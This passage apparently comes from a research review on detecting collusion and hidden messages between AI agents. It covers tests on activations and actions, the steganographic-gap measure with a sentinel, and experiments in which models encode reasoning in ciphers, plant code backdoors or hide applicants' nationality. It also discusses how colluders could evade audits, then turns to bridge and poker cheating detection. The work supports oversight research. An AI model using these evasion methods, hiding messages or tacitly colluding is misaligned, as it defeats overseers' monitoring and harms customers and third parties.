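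Shuffling existing records takes less computation than running new copies, but the overseer has to choose carefully what to shuffle. Matching one reviewer's decision on Monday's change with the other's on Tuesday's removes any agreement that comes from both reviewers facing the same difficulty, which is why Kohli's test went wrong as a collusion detector. It is safer to compare the suspected pair with other pairs who saw the same change. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a similar baseline. It estimates how often two wrong models should give the same answer to a question from how often wrong answers from all the other models match on that question. A tempting wrong option then raises the baseline instead of counting against the pair. However, if the other models are colluding too, their collusion becomes part of the baseline.

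A shuffle test can also produce a significant result whatever the data. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, studied thousands of agents that had used a small German wiki as a message board to share answers and evade restrictions. The test counted how often different agents edited the same page within a short time, then shuffled the agents' names to see what chance would produce. The first version discarded every pair of edits by the same agent before shuffling, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents. No shuffle could exceed that number, so the result looked highly significant. After Murtuza corrected the mistake, edits close together came from the same agent more often than chance would predict. The agents' own posts made clear that they had coordinated, so timing was a poor measure of coordination.

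Running a test on records known to be honest is a useful check for false positives. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) does this for three shuffle-based tests of human reviewers and finds that the false positive rate stays below the intended 1% when the reviewer assignment is honest.

Randomly withholding information gives cleaner evidence about whether messages carry hidden information. Suppose the overseer tosses a coin for each change to decide whether reviewer A gets a security report that reviewer B never sees. If nothing about the report reaches B, B's approvals should be independent of the toss. Shared training, prompts and difficult cases can't create a link, because none of them depends on the toss. The overseer also knows the coin's exact probabilities, which is one of the conditions that make a valid test possible.

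This test works only if A has no legitimate way to tell B about the report. If A is allowed to write that the change looks risky, B has an innocent reason to respond. The test also misses reviewers who use a shared key to decide which changes to approve together, because they do not need to pass on anything from the report.

### Honest groups that resemble colluding ones

A detector that separates colluders from ordinary agents may be responding to a difference between the two groups other than collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* demonstrates this in the simulated committees described earlier, using detectors that read models' internal activations. The same problem can affect monitors of actions and outcomes.

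The colluders had a secret instruction and, if there were at least two of them, a private channel. The study added several groups that shared some of these features without colluding. In one, agents had a private instruction and a channel but used them to make sure the committee examined the evidence properly. In another, agents received the full instruction to collude, along with a note saying they had decided to refuse. In a third, members openly declared a preference for the option the colluders wanted. In a fourth, the chair publicly announced that cost and deadlines favoured that option.

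An early version of the benchmark had no such groups, and a detector scored perfectly on it. But the detector also flagged every "colluder" that had no partners, so it could not have been detecting coordination. After the extra groups were added, a reconstruction of a published detector flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, compared with 19% of ordinary agents. It was mostly detecting that an agent had received a private instruction. Even a simple classifier that used only features such as message length and speaking order scored 0.883 at separating colluders from ordinary agents, where 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.542 at separating colluders from refusers.

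In the study's second task, boards reviewed code. Honest boards sometimes approved flawed code too, so their votes could look like collusion. The rule based only on votes still ranked colluding boards above honest ones very well, scoring 0.98, but it caught only 15% of successful collusion when the false positive rate was held to 1%.

Behavioural monitors need similar comparisons. If the suspects may talk to each other, the baseline should include honest agents who talk. If a change in costs could push everyone towards the same choice, the baseline should include honest agents facing that change. A baseline from one task may not suit another. In the study, reusing an activation detector's threshold across the committee and code-review tasks raised the false positive rate from the intended 1% to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. Recalibrating the threshold requires only records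 of honest agents on the new task.

### Coordination without messages

The honest agents described so far act alike without taking each other into account. A reviewer that shares its partner's blind spots, for example, would make the same mistakes with any other partner. In tacit coordination, each agent chooses its action based on what it expects the others to do, and would change its behaviour if it expected them to act differently.

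People who must pick the same number without talking often choose an obvious one, such as 1, 50 or 100, which economists call a focal point. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave models questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Models told just to pick an answer matched each other more often than people did under the same instruction. They lost much of this advantage when the instruction was to coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Much of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from their similarity rather than from reasoning about a partner. Using models from the same family increased agreement substantially, but more reasoning did not.

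Agents have more scope to respond to one another when they set prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets in which four language-model agents set prices at the same time in each of 200 rounds. The agents could not communicate, but each saw a table of recent prices and was told to maximise its own long-run profit. Profits rose 79% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level in all-Claude markets, 72% in all-Gemini markets and 24% in all-DeepSeek markets.

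The independence test would not flag these markets, because the table of past prices is part of the shared context, and given that table and their own notes, the agents choose their next prices independently. Running isolated copies would not help either. The original agents were already unable to communicate, so their high prices would become the honest baseline.

The overseer needs a standard that doesn't depend on the agents' own behaviour. In Lee's simulation, that standard was the competitive price of 1.33, compared with a monopoly price of 2.05. Calculating it required the demand function, which a real overseer would have to estimate. It also matters which outcome the overseer measures. Markets of GPT agents gained no extra profit, so a test based on profits would not flag them. But their prices had drifted above even the monopoly level, which was worse for customers.

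Mixing models did not reliably lower profits in Lee's markets. Markets with one agent of each kind were significantly less collusive than uniform ones, but mixed markets as a whole were not. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that some differences between agents weaken tacit collusion, but that differences in model size alone do not. A simple instruction to avoid collusion was much more effective, bringing prices down almost to cost. Agents given that instruction would still be a poor honest baseline for an overseer, because they priced below the competitive equilibrium and would make ordinary competitors look like colluders.

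## Measuring a hidden message by what it lets the receiver do

An overseer who suspects that a message has hidden content can show it to both the suspected receiver and a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code, then compare what they do with it. If both run on the same model, they share blind spots and find the same cases difficult, so the similarities that make honest agents look like colluders largely cancel out. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, uses this comparison to define steganography. It calls the trusted agent the sentinel and counts a message as steganographic if the message helps the receiver more than it helps the sentinel.

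The paper mainly concerns a single model's reasoning, the text a language model writes for itself before it answers. Cachin's definition is hard to apply there because nobody knows the distribution of innocent reasoning. To collect a sample, an overseer would first have to distinguish innocent reasoning from reasoning that hides a message, which is the original problem. Ordinary reasoning also varies a lot between models, so a sample from one may not represent another.

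### Usable information

An encrypted letter contains as much information as the original, because someone with the key can recover every word, but it is useless to anyone without the key. In 2020 Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that captures this difference, called V-information. It measures how much a message improves the predictions of readers with particular knowledge and computing power. $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all decision rules those readers could apply.

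V-information scores readers by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer. Such probabilities are hard to compare between language models, and overseers usually care about something more concrete, such as how often a reader is right. Anwar and colleagues therefore allow any scoring rule. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to some question, $M$ the message, and $X$ whatever else the reader knows. A reader who follows rule $d$ answers $d(X)$ and scores $u(Y, d(X))$. The best average score within the family's reach, without the message, is

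$$U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \sup_{d \in \mathcal{V}} \; E\bigl[u(Y, d(X))\bigr]$$

With the message, the rules also take $M$ into account, and the best average score is $U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, M)$. Generalised V-information is the improvement:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(M \to Y \mid X) = U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, M) - U_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, this measure is the gain in accuracy from reading the message. With logarithmic scoring, it is the original V-information.

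The gain is never negative, because the definition lets readers ignore a message that would mislead them. Unlike Shannon's measure of information, the gain can increase when somebody processes the message. Translating a French note into English adds no Shannon information, but it makes the note usable by a reader who knows no French. Likewise, a sentinel that works on a message for longer may gain more from it.

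### The gap between receiver and sentinel

The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's, and the normalised gap divides this by the receiver's gain:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

When the gap is positive, the normalised gap is the fraction of the message's value to the receiver that the sentinel cannot get.

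In the earlier example of the two haulage agents, the overseer collects A's notes from past contracts and checks the fleet records to see whether A's firm had a spare lorry each time. B and a sentinel must guess whether it did, first without the note and then with it. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| What A's note contains | B's accuracy, without and with the note | Sentinel's accuracy, without and with the note | Gap, in percentage points | Normalised gap |
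|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road closures in an order set by a secret key | 50%, 100% | 50%, 50% | 50 | 1 |
| A veiled remark that the sentinel partly understands | 50%, 90% | 50%, 60% | 30 | 0.75 |
| An open statement about the fleet | 50%, 90% | 50%, 90% | 0 | 0 |
| The same open statement, when B already has a good forecast | 60%, 90% | 50%, 90% | −10 | −0.33 |

Subtracting each agent's own starting point prevents B's better forecast from counting as hidden information. If the note were blank, B would still beat the sentinel by 60% to 50%, but neither would gain anything, so the gap would be zero. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the sentinel gains more from the note than B does because it started with less information, even though it reads the note no better.

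In the first row, the notes have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, so the scheme is perfectly secure, yet the normalised gap is as large as it can be. This does not contradict the proof that no test on the messages can work, because the overseer, unlike Simmons's warden, has access to a receiver that knows the key and can be made to answer questions. The receiver must know the key, so the overseer has to test a copy of B that still has its memory, unlike the copies used for an honest baseline.

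A large gap takes fewer notes to detect than a small one. With the veiled remark, 100 notes would give a gap of 30 points with a standard error of about 6. If the remark raised B's accuracy only from 50% to 52% and did not help the sentinel, the overseer would need about 5,000 notes before the gap reached twice its standard error. These figures do not depend on the amount of hidden text, so one hidden bit about the right lorry can produce a large gap even though pages of hidden text irrelevant to the question produce none.

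### Cachin's definition as a special case

Anwar and colleagues show that the classical theory corresponds to one particular choice of question, namely whether a given message has hidden content. Suppose that half the messages do, and that the sentinel sees only the message but has unlimited computing power. Without the message, both agents can only guess, and are right half the time. They assume that the receiver always recognises a message with hidden content, so its gain is 1/2. The sentinel faces the warden's problem. Its best accuracy is $(1 + \mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance between innocent and message-carrying texts, so its gain is $\mathrm{TV}/2$. The normalised gap is therefore

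$$\tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}/2}{1/2} = 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

Perfect security means a distance of zero and a normalised gap of 1. If the two kinds of text never overlap, the sentinel always recognises hidden content too, and the gap is zero. For schemes in between, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\varepsilon$ nats means the distance is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees a normalised gap of at least 0.9.

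The assumption about the receiver is strong. When B applies its key to an honest note about road closures, it gets a random bit that looks just like a real signal, so B cannot tell from one note whether A is signalling. The assumption is more reasonable for long hidden messages, because a real one decodes to something meaningful while an honest note decodes to gibberish. The result is best read as a translation between the two theories. It doesn't give an overseer a practical test, because the overseer would first have to label the messages as innocent or not, which is what the test would be for.

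### Experiments with simulated hidden reasoning

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, a 2025 study by Zolkowski and colleagues, found that leading models could not get even short encoded messages past a monitor under standard conditions, though they could with extra help, such as private space to work in and a code agreed in advance. Because models had little hidden reasoning to measure when their work began, Anwar and colleagues simulated it, mostly with small open models. In the main experiments, one model was both sender and receiver. It wrote out its reasoning on a problem and later had to answer from that text alone, without reasoning any further.

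The simplest simulation used Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, reasoned about school mathematics problems (the GSM8K benchmark), harder multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and a puzzle about tracking a coin through a series of flips (CoinFlip). The receiver always saw the model's original reasoning. The sentinel saw a copy in which each word had a set probability of being encoded. The experimenters first spelled out all numbers as words, since Rot13 does not change digits.

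On GSM8K, the receiver's accuracy rose from about 32% without the reasoning to 91% with it, a gain of 58 or 59 points. The table gives results for two sentinels, one the same model as the receiver and the other a smaller version with 3 billion parameters.

| Probability that a word is in cipher | Gain of the same-model sentinel, in points | Gap | Gain of the smaller sentinel, in points | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
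| 0 | 59.4 | −1.0 | 77.9 | −19.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.4 | 5.2 | 60.7 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 34.9 | 23.9 | 34.1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 59.2 | 0 | 58.9 |

When the same model serves as the sentinel, the gap, as expected, starts near zero and grows with the amount of cipher until the sentinel gets nothing from the text. The other two benchmarks show the same pattern at different rates. With half the words in cipher, the normalised gap was 0.41 on GSM8K, 0.55 on MMLU-Pro and 0.20 on CoinFlip.

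An overseer who relied on the smaller sentinel would have missed real hidden content. This sentinel could solve only 15% of the problems unaided, so it had more to gain from reading someone else's working, but the gap was still slightly negative when a quarter of the words were in cipher.

A weak sentinel can also cause the opposite error. In an example from the paper's appendix, the message is a noisy measurement of the answer and has no hidden content. A receiver that uses the correct threshold is right 69% of the time, while a sentinel too crude to use the measurement is right only 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points.

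In a second experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model to avoid the words "heads" and "tails" in the coin puzzle. One copy learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another learned two codewords for each side, adding "East" for heads and "West" for tails. A third had ordinary training and no code.

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
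| Four codewords | No code | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | No code | 0.70 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Any | Identical to the receiver | About 0 |

The sentinel lacked two codewords in both the second and third rows, but the gaps are very different, probably because a sentinel with half the code can work out the rest. If the coin shows "Moon" and the next line reads "same side, West", then "West" must mean tails. The number of codewords a sentinel doesn't know is therefore a poor guide to how much it will miss.

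The last row affects which sentinel to choose. An identical copy is ideal if the suspected code depends on a key in the receiver's memory, because the overseer can leave the key out of the copy. If the model learned the code in training, an identical copy can decode it too, so the gap disappears even if the code would fool a human reader.

### A cipher that the sentinel could read

The third simulation came closest to a realistic threat. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to solve programming problems while planting a backdoor, a flaw that makes the program misbehave on one secret input. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned the model to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters, so that "th" becomes "gx". They then asked the fine-tuned model and several untrained sentinels to recover the secret input from the reasoning. They excluded cases where the input appeared in plain form.

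| Fine-tuning examples | Secrets recovered by the receiver | By GPT-4.1 | By GPT-5 | Normalised gap with GPT-4.1 | Normalised gap with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.2% | 52.3% | 32.5% | −0.11 | 0.32 |
| 3,000 | 81.4% | 73.6% | 42.1% | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 4,000 | 90.3% | 86.7% | 46.1% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 30.3% | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 23.5% | 24.7% | 0% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

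The paper's detailed figures only partly support its description of the gap as increasing steadily with training for every sentinel. With GPT-4.1 as sentinel, the normalised gap hardly changed between 3,000 and 5,000 examples, and with GPT-5-mini it fell from 0.55 to 0.35 at the end. The cipher also hid very little from GPT-4.1, which recovered almost as many secrets without any training in the cipher.

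The maximum gap of 1.00 with GPT-5 is misleading for two reasons. First, GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when given the cipher, possibly because its safety training discourages it from handling disguised text, so its score understates what it could have read. Second, the receiver itself recovered fewer than a quarter of the secrets after 6,000 examples. Between the last two rows, the gap with GPT-5 fell from 56 to 24 percentage points while the normalised gap rose to its maximum. An overseer should look at both the percentage-point gap and the normalised gap, and check that the sentinel is attempting to decode the messages.

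### Making the sentinel stronger

If the gap measures hidden content, it should shrink when the sentinel gets better at decoding. Anwar and colleagues tested this on the two-codeword coin puzzle by making untrained sentinels reason for longer. Whenever a sentinel was about to finish, they added "Wait" to its reasoning, until it had used a fixed budget of text. Larger budgets reduced the gap. The sentinels also stated more often that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails, which suggests that they had broken the code.

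They also trained a model to paraphrase the four-codeword reasoning, rewarding it for reducing the gap and penalising it for making the receiver's answers worse. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. The receiver's gain stayed at 51 points, while the sentinel's rose from about 4 points to 48. In samples, the paraphraser had translated the codewords back into "heads" and "tails". A paraphraser trained without the reward for reducing the gap left the normalised gap at 0.91.

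That result is more encouraging than past results for paraphrasers not trained against a particular code. Anthropic has looked for hidden reasoning in its own models by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on a paraphrased version. It treats a difference in performance between the two copies as evidence of a code. The method assumes that paraphrasing removes the code and leaves the meaning intact.

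To test this assumption, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model to hide a loan applicant's nationality, English or Welsh, in a summary of the application. Two of the six codes they tried used formatting, such as capital letters in the headings, two used wording, such as choosing "job" or "employment", and two used substance, such as presenting a master's degree as a strength or as overqualification. The invented loan decisions depended entirely on nationality, while the financial facts alone predicted about 70% of them.

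Before any paraphrasing, the receiver decoded every decision correctly with all six codes. A paraphraser with instructions adapted from Anthropic's fully removed only one code, which used the active voice for one nationality and the passive for the other. A more aggressive paraphraser disrupted all the codes hidden in formatting and wording, but it damaged the content of about 16% of summaries, in one case turning annual expenses into monthly ones. Neither paraphraser had much effect on the two codes hidden in the substance of the summaries, which rewording is not meant to change, and the receiver still decoded at least 95% of those decisions correctly.

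The steganographic gap was positive for all six codes, ranging from 27 to 52 points. The largest gap, for summaries with coded headings, was partly an artefact of their unfamiliar style. The sentinel did no better than chance on them, but when it first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which would cut the gap from 52 points to about 35. The second-largest gap, 48 points, seems to have been real. That code added invented concerns, such as a missing credit history, which misled the sentinel but which the receiver had learned to ignore.

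### When everyone can read the code

Another loan experiment tested whether the measure stays low when there is a code but no secret. English applicants were always refused and Welsh applicants always accepted. Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to write gloomy summaries for the English and cheerful ones for the Welsh, without mentioning nationality, and then to predict the decision from the summary. Its predictions were about 90% accurate. The sentinel was the same model before this training.

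With the summary, both models predicted 88% of the decisions. The receiver had gained 11 points and the sentinel, which started lower, about 22, so the normalised gap was −1.00. When the models had to predict the applicant's nationality instead, neither gained anything and the gap was zero. By this definition, the model that wrote the summaries was not using steganography, because any capable reader could pick up the tone. But the summaries still carried a discriminatory rule, and an overseer who looked only at the gap would have let them through. To catch a public code like this, an overseer has to read the messages with the right question in mind, which ordinary monitoring can do.

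Public codes may become private with more training. Farquhar and colleagues found that a model began with a code in the tone and moved to a private one after much longer training. Anwar and colleagues imitated that experiment but could not train their model stably for long enough to see this change.

### From one model's reasoning to two agents' messages

Anwar and colleagues call the extension to separate agents trivial, and in the mathematics it is. In practice, an overseer can use this kind of audit only under three conditions:

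- It must be possible to intercept the message and replay it to both the receiver and the sentinel.
- The overseer must be able to test the receiver's response in a controlled setting, where it does no real or irreversible harm.
- The hidden content must affect the receiver's behaviour within the period of the test, which rules out a receiver that stores the information for later.

A company that audits its own model's reasoning can usually meet all three. The first is much harder to meet when two haulage agents belong to rival firms. The auction's operator may see every note but has no right to a copy of B, let alone one with B's memory and key. A note may also make sense only to a reader who has seen weeks of earlier correspondence, so the sentinel would need to read all of that too.

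The sentinel should also know what B legitimately knows. If A and B have worked together for a year, a remark about "the Tuesday run" may mean something to B and nothing to a newcomer. This produces a positive gap even though A and B are hiding nothing, and the measure cannot distinguish it from a code. Testing several sentinels of different ability helps rule out a difference in skill as the cause of the gap, but not a difference in private knowledge.

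Measuring what a message lets the receiver do cannot detect collusion that needs only a shared key, such as taking turns winning auctions, because there is no message to replay. The overseer still has to examine the agents' joint pattern of actions in those cases.

The overseer must also ask the right question, because the same texts can show a large gap on one question and almost none on another. In one of the Rot13 experiments, Anwar and colleagues left digits unchanged and planted remarks in half of the reasoning texts, such as a statement that the model knew it was being evaluated. With every word in cipher, the sentinel solved 90.0% of the GSM8K problems and the receiver 90.6%, because the sentinel could still read the numbers. When asked whether a text contained one of the planted remarks, the sentinel was right 50% of the time and the receiver 95%, a gap of 45 points.

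Anwar and colleagues also suggest a version that needs no question. The overseer gives both agents the message with many different prompts and looks for systematic differences between their outputs. None of these experiments tested this version, and it would have to distinguish hidden knowledge from differences in style.

Whether agents could collude this way unprompted depends on their skill at passing hidden messages rather than at reasoning in secret. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) tried to teach models both skills through examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the models learned hidden messaging more readily with all three methods. The experiments on the gap thus mostly simulate hidden reasoning, the rarer skill. A test with two separate agents, a real key and a task they care about would be more informative about collusion.

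### A receiver that recognises the audit

A receiver that knows it is being tested could ignore the hidden content. Its gain would then match the sentinel's, and the gap would be zero. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is hard to do. A model that ignored its own reasoning altogether would do conspicuously badly, so it would have to perform exactly as well as the sentinel. The overseer can make that difficult by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or by using several sentinels.

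This argument is convincing for a model that needs its reasoning to solve the visible problem, but much weaker for two colluding agents, whose hidden message is added to an ordinary one. B can respond to the road closures as any honest haulier would and leave its key unused. When the overseer asks whether A's firm has a spare lorry, B can guess and achieve 50% accuracy, the same as an honest agent. B can do this without knowing anything about the sentinel.

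But B cannot ignore the signal in real auctions without giving up the profit from colluding. The overseer can therefore run the sentinel alongside B on live contracts, with the same notes and market data, and compare their bids. If B's real bids track A's spare lorries 90% of the time and the sentinel's only 50%, B's poor guesses in the audit are no longer evidence that it is innocent. This comparison no longer corrects for what B knew before it read the note, so an innocent source of information could produce the same difference. However, it does not require a copy of B, and B can defeat it only by bidding as if it had never received the signal.

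## Tests on the records of bridge and poker games

Bridge officials have long had to catch collusion without seeing the messages. Two partners playing online can telephone each other during a hand without their opponents knowing. But the platform records every bid and every card, including each player's hidden cards, so an investigator can compare each decision with the information the player was entitled to use.

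In *Collusion Detection in Online Bridge*, Yan (2010) thought it "very hard if not impossible" to stop partners from communicating, and proposed that a program search the game records instead. Expert committees already did this by hand at face-to-face tournaments. They could not keep up with thousands of online games a day, so bridge site managers relied mostly on tips from players.

### A bid that makes sense only with the partner's cards

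In bridge, two pairs of partners compete, and each player starts with 13 cards that nobody else can see. The players first hold an auction, in which each bid names a trump suit and the number of tricks, or rounds of play, that the bidder's side promises to win. Bids also tell the partner something about the bidder's cards, but only through conventions that the opponents know too.

Yan's test works out two sets of reasonable actions for each decision. The first contains what an honest player might do with their own cards and the public bids. The second contains what the same player might do if they could also see their partner's cards. The test flags an action that is in the second set but not the first.

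Yan gives an example from a real online session, in which North and South were partners and held these cards:

| Player | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A K J 6 4 3 | 9 2 | 7 5 | K Q 3 |
| South | Q 5 2 | 8 6 4 | A J 10 8 6 | 5 4 |

South passed, West bid one heart, North doubled and East bid two hearts. By convention, North was using the double to ask for South's best suit, which was clearly diamonds. Yan's analysis therefore gives three diamonds as the only honest bid. South instead bid two spades, holding only three spades, and everyone else passed.

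Two spades is the obvious bid to anyone who can see North's cards, because the partners have nine spades between them, including the top four. North's double was a mistake, and South's odd bid made up for it, although South had no legitimate way to know about the mistake.

The same comparison works for a penalty double, a call that raises the stakes because the player expects the opponents to fail. A side that bids at level $n$ must win $n + 6$ of the 13 tricks, so its opponents need $8 - n$ tricks to defeat it. A double is suspicious if the doubler would expect fewer tricks than that from their own cards and the earlier bids, but the two partners' cards together are enough.

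A single suspicious bid is weak evidence. South might have guessed, clicked on the wrong bid or had an unusual idea that happened to work. If honest players make such a bid in 2% of critical decisions and cheats do in 10%, each suspicious bid multiplies the odds that South is cheating by five, and each critical decision without one lowers them slightly. Ten suspicious bids in 100 critical decisions would multiply the odds by about 4,600.

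That figure depends heavily on how often honest players make such bids. If honest players of South's standard make them 5% of the time, the same record multiplies the odds by only about eight. Yan therefore wanted the program to model players of different skill and to record which conventions each pair used. The paper is a proposal and reports no working detector. It suggests testing a detector on games in which the experimenters have secretly told some pairs to cheat.

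### Measuring who gains from whose actions

Yan's method needs expert knowledge of what a reasonable bridge player would do. In *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) looked for something colluders would do in any game, which is to help each other and hurt the other players. They tested the idea on poker, in which players bet on the strength of hidden cards and the winner takes the pot.

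The colluders in Mazrooei and colleagues' tests combined legal moves but did not share cards. For example, one player would raise the bet and the partner would raise it again, whatever cards the partner held, to drive a third player out. The researchers expected their method to also catch players who share cards, but did not test this.

The method starts with a value function, which estimates how much each player can expect to win from any point in the game. Suppose it estimates that player A will win 2 chips on average. B then raises, and the estimate for A goes up to 5. The method credits B's action with a gain of 3 for A. If the next card lowers the estimate to 1, the method attributes the drop of 4 to luck.

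Adding up these changes over a hand gives a collusion table. The entry for the effect of player $k$ on player $j$ is

$$C(j,k) = \sum_{\text{actions } a \text{ by } k} \bigl[V_j(\text{after } a) - V_j(\text{before } a)\bigr]$$

where $V_j$ is the value function for player $j$. Apart from any advantage due to seating, the entries in a player's row, including the one for luck, add up to what that player won or lost. This is an example from the paper, with one misprinted entry corrected:

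| Effect on | A's actions | B's actions | C's actions | The cards dealt | Result of the hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

A and B helped each other and hurt C. They lost money only because C was dealt good cards and won the hand. An investigator who looked only at winnings would have no reason to suspect them.

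Mazrooei and colleagues summarise the table with two scores for each pair. The total impact score adds up the two players' effects on themselves and each other. For A and B this is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12, compared with −10 for A and C and −14 for B and C. The marginal impact score adds up how much more each player helps the partner than the third player. A's actions raised B's result by 8 and lowered C's by 5, a difference of 13. B's actions raised A's result by 13 and lowered C's by 7, a difference of 20. The pair's score is therefore 33, while the other two pairs score −14 and −19.

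Removing luck this way works only if the value function is realistic, because it is in effect the honest baseline, and a bad one produces large effects that have nothing to do with collusion. Mazrooei (2012), in *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, the thesis behind the paper, tried a crude value function that assumed everybody would match every bet for the rest of the hand. Over a million hands between three honest players, the estimated loss that each player caused each of the others was between 89 and 359 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. With a value function based on competent play, no estimated effect was larger than 1.6 thousandths in another million hands between players using the same strategies.

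### How well the scores picked out colluders

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human play with known colluders, so they built 14 computer players for a simplified three-player poker game. Seven were strong and seven weak. Each group had one colluding pair, whose members played normally unless they met each other. They created the colluding strategies with a learning algorithm that treated 90% of the partner's winnings as the player's own. These strategies earned a pair about 53 thousandths of a big blind per hand against an honest opponent according to the paper, or 59 according to the thesis.

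The other players were meant to make detection harder. Some played honestly and well, and some always played as if the others were colluding against them. Some were "accidental colluders", who always favoured the player in the next seat, whoever that was, as a poor player might without any agreement.

Every possible trio played a million hands, for a total of 364 million. Mazrooei and colleagues then ranked all 91 pairs by their average score. They used two value functions, one based on the strong honest player's strategy and one on a strategy of intermediate quality that none of the 14 players used. They also repeated the test with a tenth of the data.

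| Value function | Hands per trio | Score | Rank of strong colluders | Rank of weak colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong strategy | 1,000,000 | Total impact | 1 | 2 |
| Strong strategy | 1,000,000 | Marginal impact | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate strategy | 1,000,000 | Total impact | 1 | 4 |
| Intermediate strategy | 1,000,000 | Marginal impact | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate strategy | 100,000 | Total impact | 1 | 4 |
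| Intermediate strategy | 100,000 | Marginal impact | 1 | 3 |

The same four pairs, two of real colluders and two of accidental colluders, took the top four places in all six rankings. An official who investigated the top four would therefore catch both colluding pairs and wrongly suspect two of the other 89. In the first ranking, the weak colluders scored 38.6 and the next pair, who were accidental colluders, scored 37.5. The margin of error was about 15, so these scores don't reliably distinguish the two pairs.

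Detecting the weak colluders is the more impressive result, because they lost money overall. Each lost about 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 15 for a weak honest player. A screen based on profits would have missed them and flagged the strong honest players, who won about 32.

An investigator could probably separate accidental colluders from real ones by comparing how a player treats different opponents in the same seat. Accidental colluders favour whoever sits in a particular seat, while real colluders change their play only when their partner is at the table. Mazrooei and colleagues did not try this comparison.

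The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Each pair's score was an average over the 12 trios that included both players, so even the smaller test, with 100,000 hands per trio, used 1.2 million hands per pair. The paper points out that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. At that rate, two professionals would need about three years to play 1.2 million hands together, even if they always sat at the same table.

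The experiment also favoured the method because the same learning algorithm produced both the players and the value functions. Human players would depart in many more ways from any strategy such an algorithm produces. Mazrooei and colleagues present the method as a screen that helps human investigators decide which pairs to look at first, and do not claim that it can prove any particular pair guilty.

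### Mutual information between actions

A collusion table requires a value function, which requires known payoffs. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) avoids this requirement by measuring the mutual information between players' actions, or how much one player's action reveals about another's. The paper reports that this method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and that an extended version was also effective in poker.

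A simple example shows why the measure can work. Suppose three players each stake one chip on a round of rock-paper-scissors. If exactly two of the three gestures appear, the players who made the winning gesture split the pot. Otherwise, everyone gets their chip back. An honest player can choose at random, and if all three do, nobody gains on average.

Suppose two of them use a shared key to make sure they never choose the same gesture. If the third player matches the winning gesture, that player shares the pot and gains half a chip. If the third player matches the losing gesture, that player loses a chip. If the third player chooses the remaining gesture, the round is a draw. The third player therefore loses an average of a sixth of a chip per round, even with perfectly random play.

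Each colluder still chooses rock, paper and scissors equally often, so neither record looks unusual on its own. But their choices have mutual information of $\log_2 3 - \log_2 2 \approx 0.58$ bits per round, because knowing one colluder's gesture rules out one of three possibilities for the other. Honest players would match in a third of rounds, so seventeen rounds without a match would multiply the odds of this kind of collusion by about 1,000.

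The signal weakens quickly if the colluders use their key less often. If they use it in one round out of ten, their profit falls to a tenth, but the mutual information falls to about 0.004 bits, and reaching the same odds takes about 2,700 rounds. In a short record, chance alone produces more mutual information than that. Over 100 rounds, honest players would average about 0.03 bits because random choices rarely balance exactly.

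Collusion is harder to detect in poker because honest players respond to each other. If one player raises, another with poor cards will often fold, so their actions have mutual information even when they aren't colluding. Both players also respond to the same public cards. An overseer would have to allow for this shared context or compare the suspects with honest pairs in similar situations, as with the code reviewers who made the same mistakes.

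Mutual information also shows only that two players' actions are related, not who benefits. Two rivals whose actions are closely related because each is trying to beat the other would have high mutual information but a poor joint result. The two methods could therefore complement each other. In the rock-paper-scissors example, mutual information would identify the pair, and the third player's losses would show that the relationship did harm.

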